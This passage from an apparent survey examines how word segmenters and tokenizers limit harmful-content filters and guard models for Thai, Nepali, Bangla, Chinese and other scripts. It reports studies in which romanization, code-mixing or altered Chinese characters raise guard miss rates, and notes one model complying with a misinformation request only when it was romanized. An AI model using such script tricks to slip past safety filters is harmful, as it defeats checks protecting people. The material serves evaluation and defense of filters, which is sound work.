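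Much of the gap between the Thai and Chinese scores comes from how the programs were tested. Most of the Chinese scores are for programs tested on the standard they were trained on, while most of the Thai programs were tested on several. DeepCut was trained on BEST and scores 97.5 there, but between 76.7 and 85.6 on the other six sets. Most of this drop comes from the sets' differing conventions. DeepCut had also seen most of the BEST test lines during training, but this explains little of the drop. It scored 93 in an earlier test on unseen BEST lines, against 96 on the lines in the newer test when scored the same way.

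Test lines that also appear in the training data can affect scores more when the test is small. One common Thai test has only 160 lines of social-media text, and 159 of them also appear in a popular training set. A model by Chay-intr and colleagues scored 97.3 on the test when trained on the full set. It scored 88.0 after they removed the test lines, near copies of them and a small sample for tuning. A very high published score on this test may therefore reflect memorization.

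*Joint Khmer Word Segmentation and Part-of-Speech Tagging Using Deep Learning* (Buoy, Taing and Kor, 2021) reviews two earlier results for Khmer. One program, which labels each character according to its neighbours, reached an F1 of 98.5 on 12,468 sentences. A dictionary program had an average accuracy of 98.1% but could not handle words missing from its dictionary. These figures don't show that Khmer is easier than Thai, because each comes from its own test. People also made much of the labelling program's training text by correcting the output of its first version. If the test sentences were made the same way, the program's score may be too high.

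Agreement on words is harder to quantify for Burmese. *Syllable-based Neural Named Entity Recognition for Myanmar Language* (2019) describes a system that finds names in Burmese text using syllables, which avoids having to divide the text into words. The paper leaves neural word segmentation to future work.

### Edited text and social media

Filters mostly deal with informal writing, so a segmenter's score on news articles may overstate how well it works in a filter. The Thai comparison seems to confirm this at first. DeepCut scores about 85.5 on each of two edited collections, but 80.1 on VISTEC and 83.1 on the small social-media test.

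Other results in the same comparison don't fit this pattern. DeepCut does worse on ORCHID's technical papers than on either social-media set. The dictionary program newmm does better on social media than on the two edited collections, scoring 76.9 on VISTEC against 69.6 and 68.0. VISTEC's annotators usually kept compounds whole, as dictionaries do, which probably helps newmm.

One version of OSKut, another Thai segmenter, was trained on other social-media posts and scored 71.5 on VISTEC. A version trained on VISTEC itself scored 90.4 on lines excluded from its training. Both were trained on informal text, so informality can't explain the 19-point difference. The two collections follow different rules for dividing words, and the second version also had far more training text. Nobody has yet separated these effects from the effect of informal writing. Doing so would require edited and informal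 texts divided by the same rules.

### What a word list can find at most

Programs with similar overall scores can also differ widely in how many unknown words they find, which matters more to a filter. Emerson reports separate recall for known words, which occur in the training text, and unknown words, which do not. Unknown words made up only 2.6% to 7.4% of the test texts, so a program can miss most of them and still score well. On the Microsoft collection, an entry from France Telecom had an F1 of 95.7 and found 21.0% of the unknown words, while one from Stanford had an F1 of 96.4 and found 71.7%.

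These figures set a limit on word lists. A whole-word search finds a listed term only if the segmenter places a boundary at both edges of the term and none inside it. Benchmarks use the same condition to count a word as found. The filter's recall on listed terms therefore can't exceed the segmenter's recall on those terms. If *u* is the share of their occurrences that are unknown to the segmenter, then

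highest possible recall = (1 − *u*) × recall on known words + *u* × recall on unknown words

If a text contains 1,000 occurrences of listed terms, half of them unknown to the France Telecom program, a filter using that program could find at most 99.5% of the 500 known ones and 21.0% of the 500 unknown ones. That is about 603 in total, or 60.3%, and the filter would miss the rest even if its list were complete.

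The table applies the formula to three programs from 2005 and to two from *Tangut Word Segmentation under Extreme Resource Scarcity* (2026). Tangut, an extinct language of medieval China, has very little annotated text, so the last two give an idea of how well programs segment text when training data are scarce.

| Segmenter | Word F1 | Limit, all terms known | Limit, half unknown | Limit, all unknown |
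|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, dictionary matching | 93.3 | 98.1% | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| Chinese, France Telecom | 95.7 | 99.5% | 60.3% | 21.0% |
| Chinese, Stanford | 96.4 | 96.8% | 84.3% | 71.7% |
| Tangut, dictionary matching | 86.7 | 95.4% | 58.7% | 21.9% |
| Tangut, character labelling | 88.4 | 93.3% | 67.4% | 41.5% |

The France Telecom program is the best choice for a list of familiar words but a poor one for a list of new slang, and its F1 score does not show that difference. Newer programs do better on unknown words. In *Toward Fast and Accurate Neural Chinese Word Segmentation with Multi-Criteria Learning* (2019), a network trained on ten collections together found 83.6% of unknown words on average, compared with 74.2% when trained on one at a time. Even if it found every known word, it would find at most about 92% of a list in which half the terms were unknown.

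Slang and coined insults are likely to be unknown because they may be newer than the training text, they are rarer in the edited writing that makes up much of it, and people respell them, sometimes to avoid filters. Updating a dictionary automatically is also difficult. The program in *Operationalizing Linguistic Methods through Prompt-Engineering Skills* (2026), which searches the web for new Chinese words, found 16.8% of the 4,199 expressions in a reference list. Many of the listed expressions are rare, so the program may do better on the most common insults.

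A developer can avoid part of the problem by adding the filter's own terms to the segmenter's dictionary. In Emerson's test with a complete dictionary, the program found at least 99.4% of the words that were missing from the training text. That dictionary also contained all the neighbouring words, which isn't possible for real messages, so the gain in practice would be smaller. Still, the limits for unknown terms apply mainly to filters that combine a ready-made segmenter with a separate list. An exact word list will miss a new insult that nobody has added to it, however well the program divides the text.

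The limit does not apply to a plain substring search, or to a term that the segmenter splits the same way on the list and in the message. More importantly, these benchmarks have no labels for harm. They can't show what share of a real list is unknown to a segmenter, or whether insults are as hard to find as the average unknown word, which may be a surname or a foreign place name. The percentages in the table are therefore limits under the stated assumptions, and calculating a miss rate from them would require a text labelled for both word boundaries and harm.

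### Filters without a segmenter

Many classifiers and all guard models that read tokens have no word segmenter, so this limit does not apply to them. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026) describes a Khmer text classifier that passes text straight to the model's tokenizer. It sorts texts by topic, not harm, but a harm classifier could take its input the same way.

Some classifiers depend indirectly on a segmenter. *Khmer Text Classification Using Word Embedding and Neural Networks* (2021) discusses a set of word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Its makers divided the Khmer training text with ICU, the dictionary-based library, and the approach is sensitive to spelling mistakes and can't handle unknown words. But a classifier may still detect a wrongly divided insult that a word list would miss, because the pieces remain in the input.

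Some evidence suggests that the exact unit makes little difference to a trained model's performance. Sirichotedumrong and colleagues compared Thai models that received whole words with models that received the smallest meaningful parts of words. The models that received the smaller parts did as well or better at labelling parts of speech, finding names and classifying sentiment. Classifying sentiment is the closest of these tasks to detecting harm. However, both kinds of model received meaningful units, and tokens are often not meaningful units.

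A poor segmentation score is also weak evidence of whether a language model understands a text. Chay-intr and colleagues cite a result from *Segment First or Comprehend First?* (2025), in which GPT-4, released in 2023, reached an F1 of only 75 to 76 when asked to divide Thai into words. They attribute the low score to the model having no particular convention to follow. The six Chinese speakers in 1996 had none either, though they could all read the sentences.

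## How tokenizers split different scripts

Guard models read tokens, so the units they receive are determined by the tokenizer rather than a word segmenter. Tokenizers split some scripts into many more pieces than others. An English word usually becomes one or two tokens, while a word of Odia, a language of eastern India, can become more than fifteen. Part of this gap comes from a shortage of training text, and part comes from a rule about letters, which more text would not fix.

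### Cuts at every vowel sign

GPT-2's pre-tokenizer finds words with the pattern `\p{L}+`, where `\p{L}` stands for any character that Unicode classes as a letter and the plus sign means "one or more in a row". English words consist of letters, so they stay whole. But only half of the code points in the Nepali word नेपाली (*nepālī*, "Nepali") are letters:

| Code point | न | ◌े | प | ◌ा | ल | ◌ी |
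|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | na | e | pa | ā | la | ī |
| Unicode class | letter | mark | letter | mark | letter | mark |

In Devanagari, the script of Nepali, vowel signs are marks rather than letters, so each run of letters ends at the next vowel sign. The sign matches the part of the rule meant for punctuation and symbols and becomes a separate chunk. The next consonant starts another chunk, so the word is split into six.

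Adding marks to the pattern, as in `[\p{L}\p{M}]+`, fixes this by keeping the word in one chunk. OpenAI had already made this change for GPT-4o when Regmi and colleagues measured the old rule's negative effects. Velayuthan and Sarveswaran (2024), in *Egalitarian Language Representation in Language Models*, had also blamed pre-tokenization for poor results in Tamil, Sinhala and Hindi. They proposed a larger change, building tokens from grapheme clusters instead of bytes.

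### Why more text cannot help

Suppose the pre-tokenizer cuts a text *s* into *P(s)* chunks, and the tokenizer turns it into *T(s)* tokens. Regmi and colleagues prove the limit mentioned in the first section, which in these symbols is

*T(s)* ≥ *P(s)*

Byte-pair encoding starts with at least one piece in each chunk and joins neighbouring pieces only within a chunk. Each join replaces two pieces with one, so a chunk always keeps at least one piece. The pieces left at the end are the tokens, so there are at least as many tokens as chunks.

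The proof does not depend on the vocabulary size or the training text. Dividing both sides by the number of words gives a floor for fertility, which anyone can calculate by counting chunks, without training a tokenizer. On FLORES-200, a set of translated sentences, the floor for Nepali is 4.67 tokens per word under the letters-only rule and 1.14 when marks count as part of a word.

This floor would have little practical use if real tokenizers stayed far above it. To test whether they do, Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule. Both tokenizers in a pair had the same vocabulary size and training text, which was half English and half the test language. They chose the other four languages in advance to cover a wide range of predicted effects.

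| Language | Floor, letters only | Measured, letters only | Floor, marks included | Measured, marks included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.15 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.14 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.19 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 1.26 | 2.11 |

All figures are tokens per word. The letters-only tokenizers came within 2.2% of their floors because the rule had left them almost nothing to join. The repaired tokenizers were 18% to 67% above their floors and are now limited by vocabulary size, which a developer can change. The repair also made English text 1.6% to 2.4% longer in tokens, because whole words of the other language took up vocabulary entries that English had used.

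The test described in the first section, which raised the share of Nepali in the training text from 5% to 95%, fits this account. Fertility fell only from 4.84 to 4.76 tokens per word under the letters-only rule, but from 1.97 to 1.47 when the rule included marks. At 95% Nepali, the letters-only tokenizer was so close to its floor that unlimited Nepali text could have lowered its fertility by only another 0.09 tokens per word.

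### Why Llama 3 is below the floor

One result seems to contradict the proof. Regmi and colleagues class the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 model as letters-only, yet it uses just 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, well below 4.67. They do not explain this.

The explanation is that there are two letters-only rules. OpenAI replaced GPT-2's rule with one called cl100k, and Zai and Klampanos (2026), in *Peek2*, describe how it works. It allows one character that is neither a letter nor a digit to attach to the letters after it. This mostly serves to keep a space together with the next word, but a vowel sign is also neither a letter nor a digit, so it attaches to the next consonant:

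| Rule | Chunks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, letters only | न / ◌े / प / ◌ा / ल / ◌ी | 6 |
| cl100k, letters only | न / ◌ेप / ◌ाल / ◌ी | 4 |
| Marks included | नेपाली | 1 |

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, use this newer rule with at most small changes. The proof still holds for them, but they have fewer chunks, so the floor is lower. If the average Nepali word shrank in the same proportion as this one, the floor would be about 3.1, and Llama 3 would be above it. This is a rough estimate from one word, and an exact floor would require running the newer rule on the same sentences.

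This difference affects estimates of how widespread the problem is. Regmi and colleagues examined 3,479 repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Among the most downloaded text-generation models that they could classify, 63.3% had a letters-only rule, and these accounted for 72.5% of downloads. But in their list of the most common patterns, 756 repositories have the newer form of the rule and 325 have GPT-2's. The published floors are therefore too high for most of the affected models, although the newer rule still cuts words at vowel signs. The count also includes models that people use only for English, where the rule causes no loss.

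A lower floor doesn't guarantee a low token count. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 6.98 tokens per Nepali word and Qwen2.5's uses 6.57, while Llama 3's uses 3.76 under nearly the same rule. Most of that difference must come from how many Nepali pieces each vocabulary contains.

### Counting tokens without words

Calculating fertility requires a word count, which most programs get by splitting text at spaces. The Thai sentence from the first section, "the student goes to school", has no spaces, so these programs count it as one word. GPT-2's rule cuts it into seven chunks, so its fertility would be at least 7. If the sentence has three to five words, as the Thai conventions allow, seven tokens would give a fertility between 1.4 and 2.3.

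Regmi and colleagues therefore leave fertility undefined for scripts without spaces between words and report tokens per 100 characters. The floors for four of these languages are:

| Language | Letters only | Marks included | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 37.4 | 4.1 | 9.02 |
| Burmese | 63.9 | 8.4 | 7.58 |
| Lao | 39.7 | 6.7 | 5.95 |
| Khmer | 73.6 | 14.4 | 5.11 |

The ratio is the number of chunks the GPT-2 rule produces divided by the number the other rule produces. It is above 1 for all 17 abugidas tested, from 1.47 for Tibetan to 9.02 for Thai. Tibetan is lowest because both rules cut at the dot between its syllables. The ratio is exactly 1 for the Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese scripts, and close to 1 for Arabic and Hebrew, since everyday writing in these languages omits most vowel marks. Restoring the marks in a sample sentence raised the ratio to 6.50 for Arabic and 6.14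 for Hebrew. This problem affects scripture, poetry and texts for learners, so a developer who tests a tokenizer only on news articles would not notice it.

The Thai ratio does not mean that a repair would make Thai text nine times shorter. In Nepali, a repaired chunk is usually a word, and a common word can become a single token. In Thai, it is a phrase averaging about 24 characters, and few phrases that long occur often enough to get a vocabulary entry. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) found that the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, which does not split text into runs of letters, uses 37 tokens per 100 Thai characters, practically the same as the letters-only floor. The close match is a coincidence, since the two studies used different texts, but Gemma 3 is clearly far above 4.1.

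Gubler measures tokens per character for Chinese, Japanese and the unspaced Southeast Asian scripts, per syllable for Tibetan, and per word for most other languages. Because the units differ, English's 1.3 tokens per word can't be compared with Thai's 0.37 tokens per character, and Gubler warns against doing so. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) also counts characters for Chinese but words for European languages. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) reports tokens per word even for Chinese, which has the highest figure of any language it covers. It attributes this partly to the lack of word boundaries in Chinese. That lack also makes the figure hard to interpret, because it depends on how a word is defined.

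A researcher can compare languages without counting words by dividing the number of tokens in a sentence by the number in its translation. Churchill and Skiena (2026) did this for 200 languages in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*. With the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3, Shan, a language of Myanmar, takes 19 times as many tokens as English.

A low ratio can also be a bad sign. Churchill and Skiena found that T5, an older Google model trained on four European languages, uses only a fifth as many tokens for Chinese as for English. The tokenizer probably replaces whole runs of characters it lacks with a single "unknown" token, although Churchill and Skiena suppose that its vocabulary contains many Chinese characters. If it does replace them this way, a filter built on T5 would receive hardly any of the text. Regmi and colleagues guard against this error by converting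 the tokens back to text and checking whether any characters have disappeared.

### Measurements across 111 languages

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, used Qwen3's tokenizer to compare token counts for translated sentences in 111 languages. Odia needs about ten times as many tokens as English, although the texts have similar numbers of characters. Hindi has far more training text than Odia but still needs over four times as many tokens as English. Many Latin-alphabet languages with less training text than Hindi need far fewer tokens, so script predicted the token count better than the amount of available text did.

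Official support for a language made little difference to how finely it was split. Qwen3 supports Odia and Burmese but splits them more finely than Amharic and Māori, which it doesn't support. The letters-only rule may contribute, because Odia and Burmese write vowels as marks, whereas Māori uses Latin letters and Amharic has a single letter for each combination of consonant and vowel.

However, the rule doesn't explain all of the splitting. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured 6 to 10 tokens per word for Amharic and Tigrinya on most of 11 tokenizers, even though their script has no vowel signs for the rule to cut at. Google's Gemma 4, whose larger vocabulary covers the script well, needs only 2.8. N'Ko, a West African alphabet, took at least 8.7 tokens per word with every tokenizer.

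Odia provides the clearest evidence that the letters-only rule is only part of the problem. The rule forces a minimum of 4.81 tokens per Odia word, but *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports 13.60 for Qwen3 and 16.78 for Llama 3.1, so most of their tokens are above that minimum. The worst result, 18.18, is for Mistral's Tekken tokenizer, which doesn't have the rule; Regmi and colleagues class it as counting marks as part of a word. Tekken seems to have so few Odia pieces in its vocabulary that it breaks the text down almost to single bytes. More training text can't help a tokenizer that cuts at every vowel sign, but removing the cuts helps little if the vocabulary has no Odia words.

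### How much text a filter can see

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, which is called its window. For small classifiers, 512 tokens is a common limit. The number of words that fit is

words in the window = window length / fertility

The letters-only tokenizer from the Nepali pair fits about 107 Nepali words into 512 tokens (512 / 4.78), and the repaired one fits about 324 (512 / 1.58). The letters-only tokenizer fits about 400 English words into the same number of tokens.

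Large guard models have much longer context windows. Qwen's instructions for running Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model built on Qwen3, set the window to 32,768 tokens. *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a software library that reproduces several companies' tokenizers, lists the same tokenizer for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so the Qwen2.5 measurements should also apply to this guard. By those measurements, its window holds about 26,000 English words, 5,000 Nepali words or 2,400 Odia words. The guard's instructions and list of forbidden categories take up part of the window, so the real numbers are somewhat lower. Even 2,400 words is far more than most people type into a chatbot, so window length is unlikely to explain why a guard of this size misses a short harmful request. It could matter for long documents and conversations.

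The software around the model determines how longer input is handled. PyTorch's *llama3_tokenizer* sets no maximum length by default, but cuts the input off if a developer has set one. A filter that receives only the beginning of a text can't detect anything harmful in the rest. A developer can instead divide the text into several windows and check each one. A Nepali text of 1,000 words takes ten windows of 512 tokens with the letters-only tokenizer and four with the repaired one. More windows require more computation and create more places where a harmful passage can be split into two halves that may each look harmless.

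### Half a character at a time

A token can be smaller than a character. Devanagari characters take three bytes each, and dozens of them start with the same two. This pair of bytes is so frequent that byte-pair encoding tends to make it a token. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4's tokenizer splits the letter अ into one token for its first two bytes and another for its third. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) notes that such splits mostly affect emoji and Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters.

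Firestone and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tokenizer. Byte-level tokenizers, such as those of OpenAI, Qwen and Llama 3, can learn any sequence of bytes as a token, including one that ends in the middle of a character. Byte-fallback tokenizers, such as those of Gemma and Mistral's older models, learn only tokens made of whole characters. They use single bytes for characters missing from the vocabulary, so rare characters can still be split.

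Tokens that contain only part of a character can cause trouble when a filter checks an answer while the model is still writing it. If the software converts each token to text separately, the partial character becomes a replacement symbol, usually a question mark in a black diamond, and converting the next token doesn't restore it. Firestone and colleagues show that a twelve-token Sanskrit phrase comes out wrong when a program converts the first five tokens and the last seven separately. A filter that checks this text against a word list would miss a listed word if even one of its characters had been lost.

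The usual solution is to hold text back until its last character is complete. Hugging Face's server software adopted this after a user reported garbled text, and other widely used servers followed. In *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026), a decoder that kept its state from the first token onward reproduced every test sequence correctly.

Some guards read tokens directly instead of converting them to text first. Qwen3Guard-Stream, described in *SalamahBench* (2026), gives a new safety label after each token, based on all tokens so far. No bytes are lost, but some labels come when the last character is still incomplete. This may cause false alarms more often than misses. Under the scoring rule in *NExT-Guard* (2026), a text counts as unsafe if a streaming guard triggers at any point, so a later token can correct a miss but not a false alarm. Qwen3Guard-Stream has between six and seven chances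 to trigger on a Nepali word, and one or two on an English word. None of these works measured whether false alarms are more common in Nepali.

A different problem arises when the chatbot and the guard have different tokenizers. Qwen tells developers to convert the chatbot's output into Qwen3's tokens and feed them to the guard little by little. But tokenizing a text in pieces forces a token boundary wherever two pieces meet, so the guard may receive tokens that the complete text would not have produced. Waiting until a chunk is complete avoids this, because no token crosses from one chunk into the next. This means waiting for the end of a word in English, but it can mean waiting for the end of a phrase in Thai, with a rule that includes marks.

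### Which tokenizer each guard inherits

Developers usually make a guard by training an existing language model further, and the guard keeps that model's tokenizer. Regmi and colleagues measured the Nepali figures in this table on the base models' tokenizers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) compares the Qwen3Guard models with most of the other guards in the table.

| Guard model | Base model | Rule for words | Tokens per Nepali word | Tokens with part of a character |
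|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | letters only, newer form | 6.57 | yes |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Qwen2.5 | letters only, newer form | 6.57 | yes |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 | letters only, newer form | 3.76 | yes |
| NemoGuard | Llama 3.1 | letters only, newer form | 3.76 | yes |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | not based on letters | 3.13 | single bytes only |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B | not based on letters | not measured | single bytes only |
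| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | marks included | 2.32 | yes |

Llama Guard 4 uses Llama 4's tokenizer, which neither Regmi nor Firestone and their colleagues examined. The census lists Qwen3.5 with a rule that includes marks, so a future guard built on it would inherit the fix.

The studies behind the table measured the length and cost of text, and none counted the harmful messages that a guard missed, so the table does not rank the guards by how well they detect harm. Token counts are also not a reliable guide to how well a model learns a language. Meister compared 29 models that were identical except for their tokenizers. Across the 31 languages in the training text, fertility had no significant correlation with how well the models predicted text. Tokenizers that split more characters tended to produce worse models, but those tokenizers also differed in other ways that may explain this.

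Models can also reassemble words that the tokenizer has split. Mehta and colleagues took an intermediate internal state from a model and had the model turn it back into text. The name "Layla" enters as three tokens, *L*, *ay* and *la*. The model had formed "Lay" by its first layer and the whole name by its fifth. The researchers found the same pattern in several languages, including Gujarati. A guard might therefore recognize a harmful word from its pieces, but only tests on harmful text can show how often it fails. Their method generally recovered more words and word parts in larger models. Guards are often small (Qwen3Guard's smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters), so a guard may be worse at recognizing split words than the chatbot it protects.

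## Experiments that give filters the same text in different written forms

Token counts measure how finely a tokenizer splits a guard model's input, not how often the guard misses harmful text. Researchers can test whether written form matters by giving a filter the same message in several forms and comparing its verdicts. The most detailed experiments use Bangla, which many people type in Latin letters, and Chinese posts with altered characters. In both languages, models changed many verdicts when only the written form changed.

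### Comparing verdicts item by item

Suppose a filter misses 40% of the harmful posts in a Thai-script collection and 60% in a romanized Thai collection. The script may cause the difference, but the romanized posts may also contain subtler insults. A paired design rules out the second explanation by including every message in each written form, with the same label. Differences in topic or labelling then can't explain differences in the filter's verdicts.

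Pairing also reveals changes that averages hide. If a filter misses 40 of 100 harmful messages in each of two forms, its miss rate is 40% both times. But it may miss 40 different messages each time, in which case the written form changed 80 of its 100 verdicts. Researchers therefore count how many verdicts flip in each direction. McNemar's test uses only these flips. If *a* verdicts go from correct to wrong and *b* go from wrong to correct, the test value is

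χ² = (|*a* − *b*| − 1)² / (*a* + *b*)

If flips in both directions were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

In these experiments, the rewritten text has to keep the original meaning and stay readable, and ideally only one feature of the writing changes. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) had four native speakers rate the readability of rewritten Chinese posts from 1 (unreadable) to 5. Posts averaged 4.5 when Traditional characters replaced Simplified ones, 4.4 when words were written in pinyin (the standard romanization), and 3.5 when characters were split into their parts. If people also struggle to read a post, a filter's failure to catch it is weaker evidence of a fault in the filter.

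### Bangla in three written forms

Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six sources and wrote each in three forms. They tested existing models on 2,049 of the prompts, of which 1,351 are unsafe and 698 are safe. Of the unsafe prompts, 314 are offensive without asking for harmful help, 538 ask for help with lower- or medium-risk harm, and 499 ask for help with serious harm. Of the safe prompts, 576 are product complaints turned into customer-service questions with a template.

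A translation model romanized the prompts. For the code-mixed form, a program translated each prompt into English, Hindi or Urdu and replaced about 40% of the Bangla words with their translations. The new words are in the other language's script, so this form also mixes scripts. One harmless prompt ends by asking how to get help from a seller. Without the words for the seller, the question reads:

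| Written form | "How should I ask for help?" |
|---|---|
| Bangla script | কীভাবে সহায়তা চাইব? |
| Code-mixed | কীভাবে for চাইব? |
| Romanized | kibhabe sohayota chaibo? |

In the code-mixed version, the program correctly used the English "seller" but later in the sentence mistakenly replaced সহায়তা ("help") with "for", so the sentence no longer mentions help. Nobody checked the rewritten prompts by hand, and errors like this one may have changed some verdicts. The romanized version keeps every word, but real users spell romanized Bangla in many ways, and a single program may not reproduce that variety.

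In October 2026 Kabir and colleagues ran six language models, one of them specialized in Bangla (TigerLLM), and three guard models on all three forms. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Missed, Bangla script | Missed, code-mixed | Missed, romanized | False alarms, Bangla script | False alarms, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
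| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| TigerLLM | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| **Mean of the six** | **47.0** | **49.1** | **63.4** | **0.8** | **1.9** |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 1.0 | 19.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 |

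Code-mixing had little effect on the average miss rate, while romanization raised it by 16.4 points. Even so, the six language models already missed 47.0% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script, so the change of form accounts for only about a quarter of their romanized misses. For PolyGuard and IndicGuard, whose misses roughly doubled, it accounts for about half. (A small classifier that Kabir and colleagues trained on all three forms missed at most 1% in any of them.)

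These miss rates count offensive remarks that a chatbot may be right to answer. In Bangla script, the guards missed a smaller share of the 499 most serious requests than of the full set, but romanization raised their miss rates on these requests too. PolyGuard's rose from 16% to 45%, and IndicGuard's from 16% to 52%.

Llama Guard 3 flagged more prompts, both safe and unsafe, when they were romanized, but it did not get better at telling the two apart. Its overall miss rate fell from 57.3% to 51.8%, while the share of safe prompts it flagged rose from 1.0% to 19.8%. It caught about 74 more unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about 131 more safe ones. Its miss rate on the most serious requests stayed at about 37%. Most of the safe prompts are ordinary complaints about products, so false alarms could be even more common on harmless messages that are more ambiguous.

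Llama Guard 3's results also show why item-by-item comparison matters. Its accuracy across all prompts was similar in Bangla script (61.9%) and romanized form (59.1%), but it judged only 44.7% of prompts correctly in all three forms. It therefore got 17.2% of the prompts right in Bangla script but wrong in at least one other form.

For the language models, Kabir and colleagues used four labels, from safe to severe, and counted how often romanization changed a correct label to a wrong one or the reverse. About 260 of Command A+'s labels went from correct to wrong and about 14 went from wrong to correct, for a McNemar value of about 219. For Gemma 4 the counts were about 64 and 49, for a value of 1.7, which is well within chance. The other four models all got significantly worse. Command A+ labelled 91.7% of the romanized prompts safe, compared with 66.3% in Bangla script, so it may have labelled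 text safe when it couldn't interpret it.

The effect of code-mixing was about the same whether the inserted words were English, Hindi or Urdu. It also varied little with the share of words replaced, so Kabir and colleagues conclude that the change of form itself causes the damage. The evidence for this is limited because the program replaced close to 40% of the words in most prompts. Prompts with only one or two foreign words, or with mostly foreign words, might give a different result.

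The content of a prompt could matter more than its form. The hardest source was BanglaSafe, whose prompts come from Bangladeshi court records and news reports, while most of the other unsafe prompts come from English test sets. On average, the six models correctly labeled only 9.0% of the BanglaSafe prompts in Bangla script and 6.8% in romanized form, compared with 36.4% and 27.1% for LinguaSafe, the largest source.

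### Missed prompts and harmful answers

A model that fails to label a request as harmful doesn't necessarily help with it. Kabir and colleagues also had the six language models answer the unsafe prompts and measured harmful compliance, the share of the 1,037 harmful requests that a model complied with. Harmful compliance was 35.8% in Bangla script, 36.6% in the code-mixed form and 34.0% in romanized form, so on average the written form made hardly any difference.

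That average combines increases and decreases. Compliance rose under romanization for Gemma 4, Llama 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, from an average of 35.8% to 41.1%. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, refused a request in Bangla script to write misinformation about a political candidate, but complied when the same request was in Latin letters. For Command A+ and TigerLLM, compliance fell from an average of 35.9% to 19.9%. These two models also responded appropriately to only 25% and 33% of the romanized offensive prompts, for which the appropriate response was usually a useful reply. They probably complied less because they understood the romanized prompts less well.

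The compliance figures are less certain than the miss rates because the two AI judges that scored the answers agreed in only 48.2% of cases on whether a model had complied. A third model settled their disagreements. The judges agreed in 81.9% of cases on whether an answer was appropriate. By that measure, romanization did make the models worse, and the share of appropriate answers fell from 78.3% to 68.0%.

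Kabir and colleagues then calculated how much harmful compliance would remain if a guard had blocked the prompts it flagged. With PolyGuard, the rate would be 19.6% in Bangla script and 22.5% in romanized form. With IndicGuard, it would be 16.5% and 22.6%. Romanization raises harmful compliance much less than it raises the guards' misses, partly because the models behind the guards refuse or misunderstand some of the prompts that get through.

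Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, tested understanding more directly by asking five language models to explain 53 Bangla insults, each written in three ways. People checked the 265 answers for each form. They judged 236 answers correct for insults in Bangla script, 222 for romanized insults and 202 when extra spaces interrupted the words. However, gpt-oss-120b understood romanized Bangla better than Bangla script.

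The models also repeated the insult in fewer answers when spaces broke up the words (68.7% instead of 92.8%). These answers were often confused or nonsensical, so the drop is not clear evidence of caution. Habib and colleagues blame the tokenizer after reading the answers, but they did not compare tokenizers. Repeating an insult is also a weak measure of harm when the task is to explain it.

### Altered Chinese characters

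The romanized prompts in *BanglaShield* might have confused human readers as well as models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *SinoGlyphBench* by testing whether people could still recognize the altered characters. They changed characters in 980 Chinese posts in two ways. One splits a character into its visible parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口. The other replaces parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. For example, 加 becomes カロ in Japanese katakana.

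Two people looked at 572 altered forms of characters without context and named the original character correctly 99.1% of the time. They identified every form that used symbols from another script, but the published percentages imply that there were only about 30 of these. The rest were characters split into parts. Wang and colleagues had chosen the alterations by hand to keep them recognizable. The test covered single characters, so it doesn't show how easily people read a whole post of altered ones.

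Twelve language models then classified the original and altered posts, in 176,916 paired evaluations. On average, the alterations raised the miss rate by 6.1 points and the false alarm rate by 4.7 points. The models had labelled only about half of the original posts correctly, and they kept 75.7% of those correct labels. Of every 100 labels, about 12 therefore went from correct to wrong, while about 7 went from wrong to correct. The net loss of 5 points in accuracy is much smaller than the number of labels that changed.

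The low accuracy on the original posts may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than an inability to read Chinese. The task had four labels, for attacks on groups, other abuse, harmless posts and unclear cases, and even two human annotators agreed only modestly before they discussed their differences. The change between paired posts is therefore more informative than the accuracy score.

To find out whether odd-looking text is a problem in itself, Wang and colleagues marked the words that determine each post's label, such as an insult and its target. They altered only these key words, only the background or both:

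| Altered text | Loss of accuracy, points | Correct labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Key words only | 4.4 | 77.3% |
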